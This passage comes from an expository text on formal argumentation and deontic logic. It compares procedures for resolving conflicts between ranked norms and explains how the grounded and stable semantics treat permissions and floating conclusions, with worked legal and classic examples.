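Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranking norm whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict anything derived so far. In the order puzzle, only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply at the start. Greedy applies the Major's, which gives ¬o, and then the Captain's, which gives h. The Colonel's order now applies, but o would contradict ¬o, so Greedy skips it. The result is {h, ¬o}, the same as under weakest link.

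Reduction starts from a guess at the final answer. It takes every norm whose condition holds if the guess is right, removes the condition, keeps the rank, and runs Greedy on the resulting norms. The guess is an answer if Greedy returns it. For the guess {h, o}, all three orders apply, so the unconditional norms are h (1), ¬o (2) and o (3). Greedy takes o, skips ¬o and takes h, which confirms the guess. The guess {h, ¬o} fails because the same three orders apply and Greedy again returns {h, o}. The only answer is {h, o}, as with last link.

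Liao and colleagues prove that these matches are general, provided that no two norms have the same rank. Greedy then gives the conclusions of the one stable extension under weakest link, and Reduction gives the conclusions of the stable extensions under last link. Even a complete ranking does not guarantee a single answer under last link. Take these norms:

```
rank 1:   a ⇒ obl(b)             rank 2:   a ⇒ obl(¬b)
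rank 3:   obl(b) ⇒ obl(c)        rank 4:   obl(c) ⇒ obl(b)
```

Given a, one stable extension accepts obl(b), since the chain through c ends in a norm of rank 4 and defeats obl(¬b). Another accepts obl(¬b), which defeats the chain at its first step, a norm of rank 1. In another example, each of three arguments defeats the next in a cycle, and Reduction gives no answer.

Greedy and weakest link can give different answers when ranks tie. In the counterexample, two norms of rank 1 derive b and c from a, and two norms of rank 2 derive ¬c from b and ¬b from c. Greedy gives two answers, {b, ¬c} and {c, ¬b}. Weakest link gives these and also {b, c}, in which neither norm of rank 2 has any effect. So the theorem may not hold for a set of norms that contains an unresolved conflict.

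Liao and colleagues do not call any procedure the right one, but the procedures can be compared by whom the corporal disobeys. They also discuss a third procedure, Optimization, which first selects norms in order of rank, as long as they can all be obeyed together, and then derives obligations. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders and drops the Captain's.

| Method | Obligations | Order the corporal disobeys |
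|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, Greedy | obl(h), obl(¬o) | the Colonel's |
| Last link, Reduction | obl(h), obl(o) | the Major's |
| Optimization | obl(¬o) | the Captain's, if the heat stays off |

Under weakest link, the corporal therefore disobeys the most senior officer. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) gives a version, taken from Jörg Hansen, in which the result looks worse. An acquaintance tells you to have a drink at a party (rank 1), your best friend tells you to drive (rank 2), and your mother tells you not to drive if you drink (rank 3). Under weakest link, you are obliged to drink and drive. One defence of this result is that your mother's instruction applies only if you drink, and only the acquaintance, whose wishes count for least, tells you to drink. But that more naturally supports Optimization's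 conclusion, that you should drive and have no duty to drink.

### Permissive norms as exceptions

In Governatori's encoding, a strong permission works as an exception to a prohibition only if it has a higher rank. Take the Australian ban on credit activities and the licence that lifts it:

```
⇒ obl(¬credit)
licence ⇒ perm(credit)
```

The two arguments attack each other. If the licence rule ranks higher, the prohibition fails and the licence holder may engage in credit activities. The holder may also refrain, because no norm requires these activities. If the two rules are equal or incomparable, the conflict remains unresolved and the licence does not establish the permission. If the prohibition ranks higher, the licence has no effect. Anyone who encodes an exception as a permissive norm must therefore also specify its priority.

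That priority may again be based on authority, time or specificity. In Bulygin's example of King Rex and the Minister, the king's permission to hunt on Saturdays still holds after the Minister's later ban only if authority takes precedence over time. Two permissive norms never conflict, so they need not be ranked against each other.

A permission can have a larger effect when two obligations already conflict. Suppose a further norm permits the Sea Watch 3 to assist and outranks the decree, while the duty to assist and the decree remain unranked relative to each other. The permission defeats the decree, so nothing opposes the duty and the ship must assist. A permission not to assist that outranked the duty would instead leave the decree in force. To give the crew a free choice, the lawgiver would need to issue both permissions.

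### Which conflicts to leave unranked

Before ranking two norms, the person encoding them should check that they conflict. Olson and colleagues give the example of "you must cook on Monday" and "helping cook in the morning is optional". These norms don't conflict, because one can cook without helping someone else cook. Neither needs to prevail, even though the second is more specific.

The norms should also belong to the same system. In an example from Pigozzi and van der Torre, a university requires applicants to send a certified photocopy of their passport, and Chinese law forbids Chinese citizens to produce one. Governatori and Rotolo would write these duties with separate operators, obl1 and obl2. A Chinese applicant cannot comply with both, but each system is consistent, and ranking one norm above the other would misdescribe both systems.

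For each remaining pair, the encoder should ask which rule, already in force when the people concerned acted, puts one norm above the other. There may be no such rule. Carpentier explains in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* that Kelsen came to hold that logic does not resolve conflicts between norms. A conflict has a solution only if the law happens to contain a rule for it, such as *lex posterior*.

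Several kinds of conflict are likely to remain:

- Two provisions of one statute may have the same authority and date, and neither may be a special case of the other.
- Two norms may overlap only in part. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* describes a ban on stopping cars in front of military bases and a duty to stop at red lights, which conflict at a red light in front of a base. Specificity does not decide between them.
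- Constitutional rights often conflict, and Burazin and Keršić report that the three principles usually cannot settle these cases.
- Authority, time and specificity may point in different directions, with no rule about which comes first.

Numerical ranks can hide such cases. If a university replaces an old rule with a new one, the new rule needs a higher number. Because the two rules then have different numbers, any number given to a foreign law that is incomparable with both ranks it above or below at least one of them.

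In the ship example, an encoder who breaks the remaining ties by hand so that the program gives an answer also decides whether the crew broke the law. Ranking the duty to assist above the decree obliges the crew to assist. The reverse ranking forbids them to assist and also permits them not to, which brings in the duty to keep clear. The encoder's decision would then appear in the program's output as a consequence of the norms. Governatori and Rotolo call such a choice ad hoc adjudication when a court makes it. It may also change the law retroactively, because the parties could not have known the outcome when they acted.

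The three principles make this easy to overlook. *Después, mas alto y excepcional* observes that they usually do not appear in legislation, and that lawyers often cite them ad hoc to justify a particular solution. An encoder can guard against this by recording the legal ground for every priority and leaving the two norms unranked where there is none.

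## Computing the grounded extension

If neither of two conflicting norms has priority, both attacks between their arguments succeed, and the semantics determines which conclusions are justified. The grounded semantics, the most cautious of the standard ones, accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then the arguments that these defend, and so on until no more can be added.

### Defence and complete extensions

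Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined this semantics for abstract arguments, using only which arguments attack which and not their content. Dung starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the second's government for refusing to recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then calls the second's government terrorist, which would excuse refusing to recognise it. Nothing attacks this last argument, and it attacks the reply, so it defends the first speaker's opening argument.

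The definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of the set attacks that attacker.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it defends all its members.
- An admissible set is a *complete extension* if it contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension.

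Where norms have ranks, "attacks" here means "defeats".

There is always exactly one grounded extension, and it can be computed by repeatedly applying a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The empty set defends only the arguments without attackers, so applying F to it gives those arguments. Applying F again adds the arguments they defend. Adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S), so repeating this step never loses an argument. With finitely many arguments, the process must therefore reach a set S with F(S) = S. This set, which may be empty, is the grounded extension, and every other complete extension contains it.

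### The algorithm and its cost

A program can compute the grounded extension by sorting arguments as it goes:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers, ignoring any attackers already rejected.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.
4. Mark the remaining arguments as undecided.

In the negotiation example, the program accepts the charge of terrorism, rejects the reply, and then accepts the opening argument.

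With n arguments, every repetition except the last settles at least one argument, so there are at most n + 1 repetitions. Each one checks at most n² attacks, so the running time grows no faster than n³. A faster program tracks how many attackers of each argument it has not yet rejected. It then processes each attack only once, which reduces the bound to n².

These bounds are polynomial in the number of arguments, but the number of arguments can be exponential in the number of rules. Suppose that a contract and a statute each lead from one duty to the next in a chain of k duties:

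```
contract ⇒ obl(p1)               statute ⇒ obl(p1)
contract, obl(p1) ⇒ obl(p2)      statute, obl(p1) ⇒ obl(p2)
...                              ...
```

There are two arguments for obl(p1), four for obl(p2) and 2^k for the last duty, obl(pk). Forty rules therefore produce over a million arguments for obl(p20) alone.

In Governatori's encoding without ranks, a program can avoid this by tracking conclusions instead of arguments, because whether one argument attacks another depends only on the conclusions they contain. In each round, the program chains the rules, skipping every conclusion that an accepted conclusion attacks, and lists the conclusions that still have an unrejected argument. The program then chains the rules again, skipping every conclusion that something on the list attacks, and accepts whatever it derives. The running time is polynomial in the size of the rule set. The program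 can also handle rules that form a cycle, because they generate only finitely many conclusions.

### The two-norm theory

The two-norm theory contains only the conflicting norms ⇒ obl(a) and ⇒ obl(¬a). All six of its arguments have attackers, so the algorithm accepts nothing in its first step and stops. The grounded extension is empty, and all six arguments are undecided.

Dung gets the same result for a standard example about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither.

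This result seems right for Nixon but is more surprising for weak permission. Weak permission is defined to require only that the prohibition obl(¬a) is unproven, and it is unproven here because the argument for it is not in the extension. But that argument still attacks permw(a), so under the grounded semantics permw(a) is accepted only if an accepted argument refutes the prohibition. Governatori and Rotolo generalise the example to a theorem about conflicted literals.

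In the Sea Watch 3 example, the grounded semantics accepts the five facts and twelve of the sixteen weak permissions. It leaves undecided whether the ship must assist, whether it must not, and whether it is weakly permitted to assist or not to assist. The duty to keep clear depends on permw(¬assistance), so it is also undecided. This duty attacks permw(¬keepClear), the weak permission to stay in the area, so that permission is not accepted either. Anyone relying on these results could find neither that the crew broke the law by staying nor that they were permitted to stay.

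### The six-rule theory

In the six-rule theory, two norms conflict over p, and obl(p) leads to obl(q), which conflicts with a separate norm requiring ¬q. Grouping the arguments by their attackers gives:

| Arguments | Conclusions | Attackers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | a | none | accepted |
| six weak permissions | permw of a, s, t and their negations | none | accepted |
| A1, A5 | obl(p), perm(p) | A2, A6 | undecided |
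| A2, A6 | obl(¬p), perm(¬p) | A1, A5 | undecided |
| A3, A7, A10 | obl(q), perm(q), t | A2, A4, A6, A8 | undecided |
| A4, A8 | obl(¬q), perm(¬q) | A3, A7 | undecided |
| A9, W1 | s, permw(p) | A2 | undecided |
| W2 | permw(¬p) | A1 | undecided |
| W3 | permw(q) | A4 | undecided |
| W4 | permw(¬q) | A3 | undecided |

The algorithm accepts seven arguments in the first round. None of them attacks anything, so it rejects nothing and stops with fourteen arguments undecided.

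The algorithm does not accept A4, the argument for obl(¬q), even though A4 uses a single unconditional norm and its only attackers, A3 and A7, both depend on the disputed obl(p). To accept A4, the algorithm must first reject A3 and A7, which requires an accepted argument that attacks them. A2 and A6 attack them but are part of the dispute over p. A4 and A8 also attack them, but A4 cannot be used to justify its own acceptance, and A8 is built on A4.

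This last restriction is specific to the grounded semantics. The set {A4} is admissible because A4 attacks both of its attackers. One complete extension contains the seven unattacked arguments, accepts obl(¬q), perm(¬q) and permw(¬q), and leaves p undecided, but it is not the smallest complete extension.

One reason to leave obl(¬q) undecided is that its status depends on how the conflict between obl(p) and obl(¬p) is resolved. If obl(¬p) prevails, the argument for obl(q) fails and obl(¬q) is accepted. If obl(p) prevails, obl(q) has full support and conflicts with obl(¬q) on equal terms. Accepting obl(¬q) now would assume the first outcome. An alternative policy, ambiguity blocking, treats obl(p) as having failed and so accepts obl(¬q).

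### Zombie arguments

The same problem arose earlier in inheritance networks, which are diagrams whose links represent generalisations such as "Quakers are normally pacifists" and whose paths of links represent lines of reasoning. John Horty and others proposed evaluating each path while building it. If two equally strong paths lead to opposite conclusions, the reasoner extends neither.

Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example of how Horty's method can go wrong. Dixon, like Nixon, is a Quaker and a Republican, so there are equally strong arguments that he is a pacifist and that he is not. Pacifists normally do not own guns. Dixon also lives in Chicago, where, in the example, people normally do. Suppose that the generalisation about pacifists is stronger than the one about Chicago. Under Horty's method, the reasoner does not extend the argument that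 Dixon is a pacifist to the conclusion that he owns no gun. Nothing then opposes the weaker argument from Chicago, so the reasoner concludes that Dixon owns a gun.

David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called such cut-off arguments zombies, because they are dead but can still do damage. The argument that Dixon has no gun is not good enough to accept, but it should still cast doubt on the argument that he has one. A3 has the same role in the six-rule theory, although the opposing norms there are equally strong.

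Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, observe that Horty's method is credulous about the second conflict because it is sceptical about the first. One remedy they consider is a third truth value alongside "valid" and "invalid", for paths that are "invalid but still destructive". In the grounded semantics, the label "undecided" serves as this third value.

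They also report that the remedy has limits, because under weak technical conditions no direct method with a fixed, finite number of truth values can always find exactly the conclusions that all extensions of an inheritance network share. Finding those conclusions is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. These results concern inheritance networks, but the grounded semantics involves a similar trade-off. It can be computed efficiently, but it misses some conclusions that the reasoner would reach however the conflicts were resolved.

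### Floating conclusions and the case for caution

A floating conclusion is one that follows whichever side of a conflict prevails, but by a different argument each time. Prakken gives the example of Brygt Rykkje, whose birthplace suggests that he is Dutch and whose name suggests that he is Norwegian. People of both nationalities tend to like ice skating, so he probably likes it too. The grounded semantics accepts neither claim about his nationality, so it does not accept that he likes skating. Prakken notes that this is generally seen as a drawback.

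Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, argues against accepting a statement merely because every extension supports it. In one of Horty's examples, which Prakken retells, one spy reports that the enemy has retreated to the forest and another that it has retreated to the mountains. Both reports imply a retreat, but since at least one spy is wrong about where the enemy went, a commander has reason to doubt both. Prakken agrees about the spies, but argues that the model should include an undercut because the contradiction undermines the credibility of each report. Where the conflict does not undermine its two sides, he would accept the floating conclusion. For example, if two interpretations of a legal norm conflict but both make the defendant liable, he sees no need for the judge to choose between them. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, in *On Floating Conclusions*, still describe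 the question as open, and the answer seems to vary by example.

Conflicting norms resemble the judge's case more than the spies'. A treaty that contradicts a decree does not make the decree less likely to exist. Horty's argument therefore gives only limited support to the grounded semantics here. Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer give a more practical argument for it in *Defeasible Normative Reasoning*. Conclusions that do not depend on any disputed norm are uncontroversial, so they provide a firm basis for action.

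Their main example shows a drawback of this caution. Wilma has registered for two conferences, and each registration gives her a duty to attend. The conferences turn out to be on the same day, far apart. University policy requires her to apply for funding if she attends either one. It seems clear that she ought to apply, but each argument for applying relies on one of the conflicting duties to attend, so the grounded semantics accepts neither argument.

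Wilma has also promised her supervisor to attend at least one of the conferences. If the underlying logic allows reasoning by cases, this promise provides a third argument, that she must attend one conference or the other and in either case must apply. This argument does not use the disputed duties, and it is in the grounded extension. A richer logic can thus recover some floating conclusions, provided an undisputed norm covers both cases.

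### Norms that belong to every maximally consistent subset

Arieli and colleagues also prove that the grounded extension has a simple description that does not mention arguments. The description uses a set of facts, a set of norms, and a set of constraints that the resulting obligations must respect, such as the impossibility of attending both conferences. A subset of the norms is maximally consistent if its obligations are consistent with one another and with the constraints, and adding any other norm would make them inconsistent. A norm is free if it belongs to every maximally consistent subset. The theorem is that the grounded extension contains an argument for an obligation if and only if that obligation follows from the facts and the free norms.

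This is a stricter test than asking what follows from each maximally consistent subset. Wilma's norms have two such subsets, each omitting one duty to attend, and the duty to apply for funding follows from each. The free norms are the promise and the two funding rules, and the duty to apply follows from these only if we reason by cases.

The theorem assumes finitely many facts, norms and constraints, and, for simplicity, classical logic. The rules for building arguments must also match the rules for deriving obligations. There are eight matching pairs, which differ in whether they allow reasoning by cases, whether one duty can trigger another, and whether facts count among the outputs. The attacks also differ from Governatori's. An argument attacks another by concluding that one of the other's norms is inapplicable, or that several of them cannot apply together. In Wilma's case, the registrations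 and the clash of dates are enough to show that the two duties to attend cannot both apply. Nothing can attack that argument, because it uses no norms. The norms have no ranks and the language has no permissions, so the theorem does not cover permw(a).

Although the theorem does not apply to Governatori's encoding, its test gives the same verdict on the obligations in both running theories. The two norms of the two-norm theory form two maximally consistent subsets of one norm each, so neither norm is free. The six-rule theory has four norms that impose obligations. If one duty can trigger another, they have three maximally consistent subsets:

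- p is obligatory, and q is obligatory if p is.
- p is obligatory, and ¬q is obligatory.
- ¬p is obligatory, ¬q is obligatory, and q is obligatory if p is.

No norm belongs to all three. The norm requiring ¬q is missing from the first, so someone could consistently follow as many norms as possible without it. This explains why obl(¬q) does not follow, with no need to trace attacks.

### Beirlaen and Straßer's framework

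In *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, Beirlaen and Straßer (2018) also use only the grounded semantics. They start from conditional obligations, such as "if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign", and determine which unconditional obligations a reasoner may detach, or infer, from them. Their language can also mark a fact as settled, meaning nobody can now change it.

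Opposite obligations attack each other, as in Governatori's encoding. A settled fact also attacks any argument that relies on an obligation the fact makes impossible to fulfil. Only attacks from facts can defeat an argument permanently, since attacks between obligations are mutual. Beirlaen and Straßer prove that two rounds are therefore always enough to compute the grounded extension in their basic framework. The first round accepts the unattacked arguments, and the second accepts every argument these defend.

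They apply the framework to several standard puzzles of deontic logic:

- **Duties that arise from a violation.** There ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be one. It is settled that there is a dog. This fact defeats the duty to have no dog and the duty to have no sign that depends on it, so the framework accepts only the duty to put up a sign.
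- **Explosion.** One norm requires p, another requires ¬p and a third requires q. From the first two, one can build an argument for obl(¬q), as in the explosion that affects standard deontic logic. But that argument relies on both p and ¬p. The logical truth that they cannot both hold attacks it, so obl(q) survives.
- **Specificity.** A cook with carrots in the garden should buy fennel for the soup, but a cook with both carrots and celery should not. If more specific arguments attack less specific ones without being open to attack in return, a cook with both should not buy fennel.
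- **Priorities.** Three norms of ranks 1, 2 and 3 require s, t and u, which are not all possible together. By weakest link, the framework accepts the duties to do t and u, and a duty not to do s.

To solve the dog puzzle, the framework drops a duty once nobody can fulfil it, because the duty can no longer guide action. A system that also assesses penalties would therefore need to record the violation elsewhere. In Governatori's encoding, a fact does not attack an obligation, so the duty to have no dog would remain. But if the second rule has obl(¬dog) as its premise, the two duties about the sign conflict, and both stay undecided.

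Beirlaen and Straßer also consider chains of duties that end in a violation. Suppose you have invited Peggy to a party and cannot withdraw the invitation. If you invite Peggy, you should invite Quincy. If you invite Quincy, you should invite Ruth. If you invite Ruth, you should not invite Peggy. The basic framework yields duties to invite Quincy and Ruth, and drops only the duty not to invite Peggy. A more cautious version adds "shadow arguments", which cannot support any duty but can cast doubt on a whole chain that ends in a violation or a conflict. This version yields no duty to invite Quincy or Ruth.

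The choice of attacks also matters when a chain of norms undermines its own starting point:

```
⇒ obl(q)      obl(q) ⇒ obl(r)      obl(r) ⇒ obl(¬q)
```

The basic framework accepts obl(q) and obl(r), because the argument for obl(¬q) relies on both q and ¬q. Under Governatori's definitions, the argument for obl(¬q) attacks itself and the arguments for obl(q) and obl(r). No accepted argument attacks it, so all three stay undecided. Neither obl(q) nor obl(r) follows by the theorem of Arieli and colleagues either, since removing any one of the three norms leaves the other two consistent. Beirlaen and Straßer's framework also accepts neither once shadow arguments are added.

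One reason for the stricter treatment is that, in the basic framework, adding an already accepted obligation as a norm in its own right can remove another conclusion. If the lawgiver enacts ⇒ obl(r), the reasoner gains a new argument for obl(¬q) that, unlike the old one, does not depend on obl(q). The two obligations now conflict on equal terms, so the reasoner has to give up obl(q). Beirlaen and Straßer prove that this cannot happen once they add shadow arguments. They leave permissions to future work, so neither version determines whether a conflict between obligations yields a permission.

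## Computing the stable extensions

The grounded semantics leaves both sides of an unresolved conflict undecided. The stable semantics, which Dung also defined, describes what would follow if a reasoner took a side in every conflict. Each complete and consistent way of taking sides is a stable extension. A set of norms may have several stable extensions, and the reasoner must then decide what to conclude from them together.

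### Definition and procedure

A set of arguments is a stable extension if no member attacks itself or another member, and every argument outside the set is attacked by at least one member. Every argument is therefore either in the set or attacked by it, so none is left undecided. *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning* (Dong, 2017) expresses this as an equation in which a stable extension equals the set of arguments it does not defeat.

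Every stable extension S is also a complete extension. S is conflict-free, so any argument X that attacks a member of S lies outside S. S therefore attacks X, which defends the member. S also contains every argument it defends. If S defended an argument Y outside S, some member Z of S would attack Y, and S would have to attack Z to defend Y, which is impossible because S is conflict-free. Since every complete extension contains the grounded extension, every stable extension does too.

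The definition gives a procedure:

1. Guess a set of arguments.
2. Discard the guess if one member attacks another or itself.
3. Discard it if some argument outside the set has no attacker inside.

With n arguments, there are 2^n sets to try. A more efficient method starts from the grounded extension, picks an undecided argument and creates two branches, one accepting it and one rejecting it. Within each branch, the method rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks and accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected. If any arguments are still undecided, it branches again. Once every argument in a branch is decided, it applies the three-step check to the set of accepted arguments.

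### The two-norm theory

The two-norm theory has six arguments and therefore 64 possible guesses. Two of them pass:

| Extension | Conclusions |
|---|---|
| N1, N3, V1 | obl(a), perm(a), permw(a) |
| N2, N4, V2 | obl(¬a), perm(¬a), permw(¬a) |

The set in the first row is stable because no argument in it attacks another, and N1, the argument for obl(a), attacks every argument outside it (N2, N4 and V2). The second set is stable for the same reasons. There is no third stable set, because a stable set without N1 must attack N1. Only N2 and N4 attack N1, and N4 is built on N2, so such a set must contain N2.

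The set {V1, V2}, which contains the two weak permissions and neither obligation, is not a stable extension. Weak permissions attack nothing, so the set passes the second step but fails the third, since it attacks none of the four arguments outside it. No stable extension represents the position that both obligations fail and that a and ¬a are therefore both weakly permitted.

The Sea Watch 3 example also has two extensions:

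| | Duty to assist prevails | Decree prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting | obligatory | forbidden |
| Not assisting | forbidden | weakly permitted |
| Alerting the authorities | no duty | obligatory |
| Staying in the area | weakly permitted | forbidden |

In the extension where the duty to assist prevails, the crew did nothing wrong by staying to help. In the other extension, they broke both the decree and the duty to keep clear by staying.

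### The six-rule theory

In the six-rule theory, the grounded extension supplies seven arguments, and the first branch can be over A1, the argument for obl(p).

If the program accepts A1, it rejects A2 and A6, which have the opposite conclusion, and W2, the weak permission of ¬p. Every attacker of A5, W1 and A9 is then rejected, so the program accepts these three arguments, whose conclusions are perm(p), permw(p) and s. The conflict over q is still unresolved, so the program must branch again, and each branch gives an extension.

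If a stable extension excludes A1, it must contain A2. A2 attacks every argument that depends on obl(p), including the one for obl(q). That leaves no argument against obl(¬q), so this branch gives only one extension.

| Conclusions | p with q | p with ¬q | ¬p with ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, and permw of a, s, t and their negations | yes | yes | yes |
| obl(p), perm(p), permw(p), s | yes | yes | no |
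| obl(¬q), perm(¬q), permw(¬q) | no | yes | yes |
| obl(q), perm(q), permw(q), t | yes | no | no |
| obl(¬p), perm(¬p), permw(¬p) | no | no | yes |

Only the conclusions in the top row hold in all three extensions, and they are exactly the ones that the grounded semantics accepts. Every other conclusion in the table holds in at least one extension, but some combinations hold in none. For example, no extension contains both permw(p) and permw(¬p), or both obl(¬p) and t.

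Holding in two of the three extensions is not evidence for obl(p). It appears twice only because accepting it leads to a second conflict, which can be resolved in two ways. Without the norm that leads from obl(p) to obl(q), there would be two extensions, one for p and one for ¬p.

### Sceptical and credulous reading

Horty distinguishes three policies a reasoner might follow when there are several extensions. The first is to pick one extension and adopt it. People often do this, but two reasoners may pick differently, so the policy doesn't determine what follows from the premises. The second is to accept whatever holds in at least one extension. The third is to accept only what holds in all of them. The first two policies are usually called credulous, and the third sceptical.

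Accepting every conclusion that holds in at least one stable extension produces a strange list of duties. The two-norm theory yields both obl(a) and obl(¬a), although no extension contains both. The conclusions make more sense as a list of positions that a party could defend. Counsel for the ship's owners could use the extension in which the duty to assist prevails, and counsel for the ministry could use the other. An agent that has to act must either choose one extension or use the sceptical reading.

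Weak permission can be read in the same two ways. Dong works with default theories, whose "proper scenarios" play much the same role as extensions. An act may count as weakly permitted if its prohibition is absent from every proper scenario, or if it is absent from at least one. For the two extensions of the two-norm theory, the stricter definition permits neither a nor ¬a, while the more lenient one permits both, since each prohibition is missing from one extension. Both definitions rely on the absence of an obligation and need no argument for permw(a).

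"Holds in all extensions" is ambiguous. It may mean that a single argument for the conclusion belongs to every extension, or only that every extension contains some argument for it. Governatori and Rotolo define both notions and use the second for justified conclusions. The two give different results when every extension contains an argument for the conclusion but no single argument for it belongs to them all.

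### A duty to report

Suppose that two norms conflict over p, and that each of the resulting duties brings with it a duty to report to the authorities:

```
⇒ obl(p)                  ⇒ obl(¬p)
obl(p) ⇒ obl(report)      obl(¬p) ⇒ obl(report)
```

There are two stable extensions. One contains obl(p) and the other contains obl(¬p), and each includes an argument from that obligation to obl(report). So obl(report) is justified even though neither argument for it is in both extensions, which makes it a floating conclusion. Both arguments also attack permw(¬report), so neither extension contains this permission to stay silent.

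The grounded semantics does not give this result. The two arguments for obl(report) depend on opposite sides of the conflict over p, so both remain undecided, as does the weak permission not to report. Someone who kept silent has broken a duty under sceptical stable reasoning, but grounded reasoning establishes neither that they had the duty nor that they were free of it.

The ship example can also produce a floating conclusion. A crew that alerts the authorities and then stays in the area without helping has broken the duty to assist if that duty prevails, or the duty to keep clear if the decree prevails. If we add a rule for each breach, each concluding that a violation has occurred, every stable extension contains that conclusion, although the violated norm differs between extensions.

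### Whether to accept floating conclusions

Makinson and Schlechta, whom Horty quotes, think that a sceptical reasoner must accept such conclusions. They call it an oversimplification to demand an argument that all the extensions share, and think the proposition only needs to be among the outputs of every extension. If they are right, any method that builds a single set of accepted arguments and draws its conclusions from that set is mistaken, including the grounded semantics. Lynn Stein, also quoted by Horty, argues that such a method must either accept one of the competing arguments, which is arbitrary, or accept none and lose the conclusion.

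Horty's main counterexample concerns an inheritance. Your parents are dying, and each has half a million dollars. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit unless you inherit from one of them. Your very reliable brother writes that your father is leaving everything to him but that your mother is leaving her money to you. Your equally reliable sister writes that your mother is leaving everything to her but that your father is leaving his money to you. Each letter implies that you will inherit half a million dollars.

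Horty would place the deposit based on the brother's letter alone. The sister's letter supports the same conclusion, but it seems to make the deposit riskier because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. Perhaps the father is leaving his money to the brother and the mother is leaving hers to the sister, so each sibling is right about their own share and you get nothing. If the second letter can reasonably lower your confidence, then a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a common argument. A sceptic may then accept the second kind of conclusion but not the first.

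Prakken replies that examples of this kind leave out an exception. We assume that people tell the truth about their intentions, but we drop the assumption once a parent appears to have told different children different things. If the model includes both the assumption and the exception, it also has an extension in which you inherit nothing, so the conclusion no longer floats. He treats another of Horty's examples similarly, in which a woman works in one city and her husband in a nearby one. People tend to live where they work and also where their spouse lives, but it would be rash to infer that she lives in one of the two cities. The couple may have settled somewhere between them, and Prakken would add this possibility to the model as a further generalisation.

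Prakken would add an undercut of both arguments for contradictory witnesses, as for Horty's two spies. Horty objects to repairs of this sort when discussing a different proposal for the yacht example. He argues that someone who adjusts the premises until the logic gives the desired answer is doing some of the reasoning that should be left to the logic. Prakken accepts this danger and asks for general principles about when to add an exception to the model, such as the principle that contradictory witnesses discredit each other.

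Whether the duty to report is justified depends on whether both conflicting norms could fail to bind. If exactly one of obl(p) and obl(¬p) is binding and we don't know which, the duty follows either way, just as Prakken's judge need not choose between two interpretations that both make the defendant liable. But if two equal and opposite norms cancel each other, neither reporting rule applies, and the duty has no support. No stable extension represents this possibility, which corresponds to the couple living between the two cities.

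Someone who infers from the conflict that p and ¬p are both weakly permitted also has this possibility in mind. They take both obligations to have failed, so they can't also rely on one of them holding to derive the duty to report. A lawgiver who wants a report in any event can avoid the problem by making that duty independent of obl(p) and obl(¬p).

### Maximally consistent families of norms

The three extensions of the six-rule theory correspond one-to-one with the three maximally consistent subsets of its obligation norms. In *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, van Berkel and Strasser prove that such a correspondence always holds in the different framework they use.

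An argument attacks others by concluding that a norm they use is inapplicable, as in the framework of Arieli and colleagues. Van Berkel and Strasser give the example of Smith, who has borrowed a weapon from a colleague and ought to return it. Smith also ought to prevent crime, and knows that the colleague plans to commit one with the weapon, so Smith cannot do both. One can argue from this constraint and the norm about preventing crime that the norm about returning the weapon is inapplicable, and vice versa.

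For each maximally consistent family of norms, the arguments that use only its norms form a stable extension, and every stable extension arises in this way. The main step of the proof concerns norms outside the family. Adding such a norm would produce an inconsistency, so the family supplies an argument that the norm is inapplicable. This argument attacks every argument that relies on the norm.

Smith's case has two families, one for each norm. Returning the weapon is obligatory in one extension, and preventing the crime is obligatory in the other. In classical logic, each implies "return the weapon or prevent the crime", which makes the disjunction a floating obligation. Van Berkel and Strasser define separate inference relations for accepting and rejecting it, and leave the choice open.

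Their theorem also shows that, in frameworks of this type, an argument belongs to every stable extension exactly when it uses only norms that belong to every family. These norms are the free norms that determine the grounded extension in the theorem of Arieli and colleagues. So when both theorems apply, sceptical stable reasoning adds exactly the floating obligations to the grounded ones.

In Governatori's encoding the correspondence can fail. Remove the norm ⇒ obl(¬p) from the six-rule theory, and three obligation norms remain:

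```
⇒ obl(p)      obl(p) ⇒ obl(q)      ⇒ obl(¬q)
```

Nothing now attacks the argument for obl(p), so it belongs to both stable extensions, which differ only over q. But there are three maximally consistent families, since any one of the three norms can be dropped and the other two kept. One family omits the norm requiring p, so obl(p) does not follow sceptically. Van Berkel and Strasser discuss this example and call the reasoning that keeps obl(p) "greedier".

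The greedier result seems reasonable if the norms come from different people, since whoever required p has not contradicted anyone. The other result reflects the fact that the three norms are jointly inconsistent and that any of them might be the one to give up. The choice affects weak permission because it determines which prohibitions remain unestablished, but Van Berkel and Strasser's system does not yet include permissions.

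Under Governatori's encoding, a stable extension can also accept more than the grounded extension when there is no floating conclusion. In the earlier chain, obl(q) leads to obl(r), which leads to obl(¬q). The argument for obl(¬q) attacks itself, so no stable extension can contain it. The argument for obl(q) attacks it in return. The only stable extension therefore accepts obl(q) and obl(r), which the grounded semantics leaves undecided.

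### When there is no stable extension

Some sets of norms have no stable extension. The simplest case is a norm to the effect that if x is not forbidden, x is forbidden:

```
permw(x) ⇒ obl(¬x)
```

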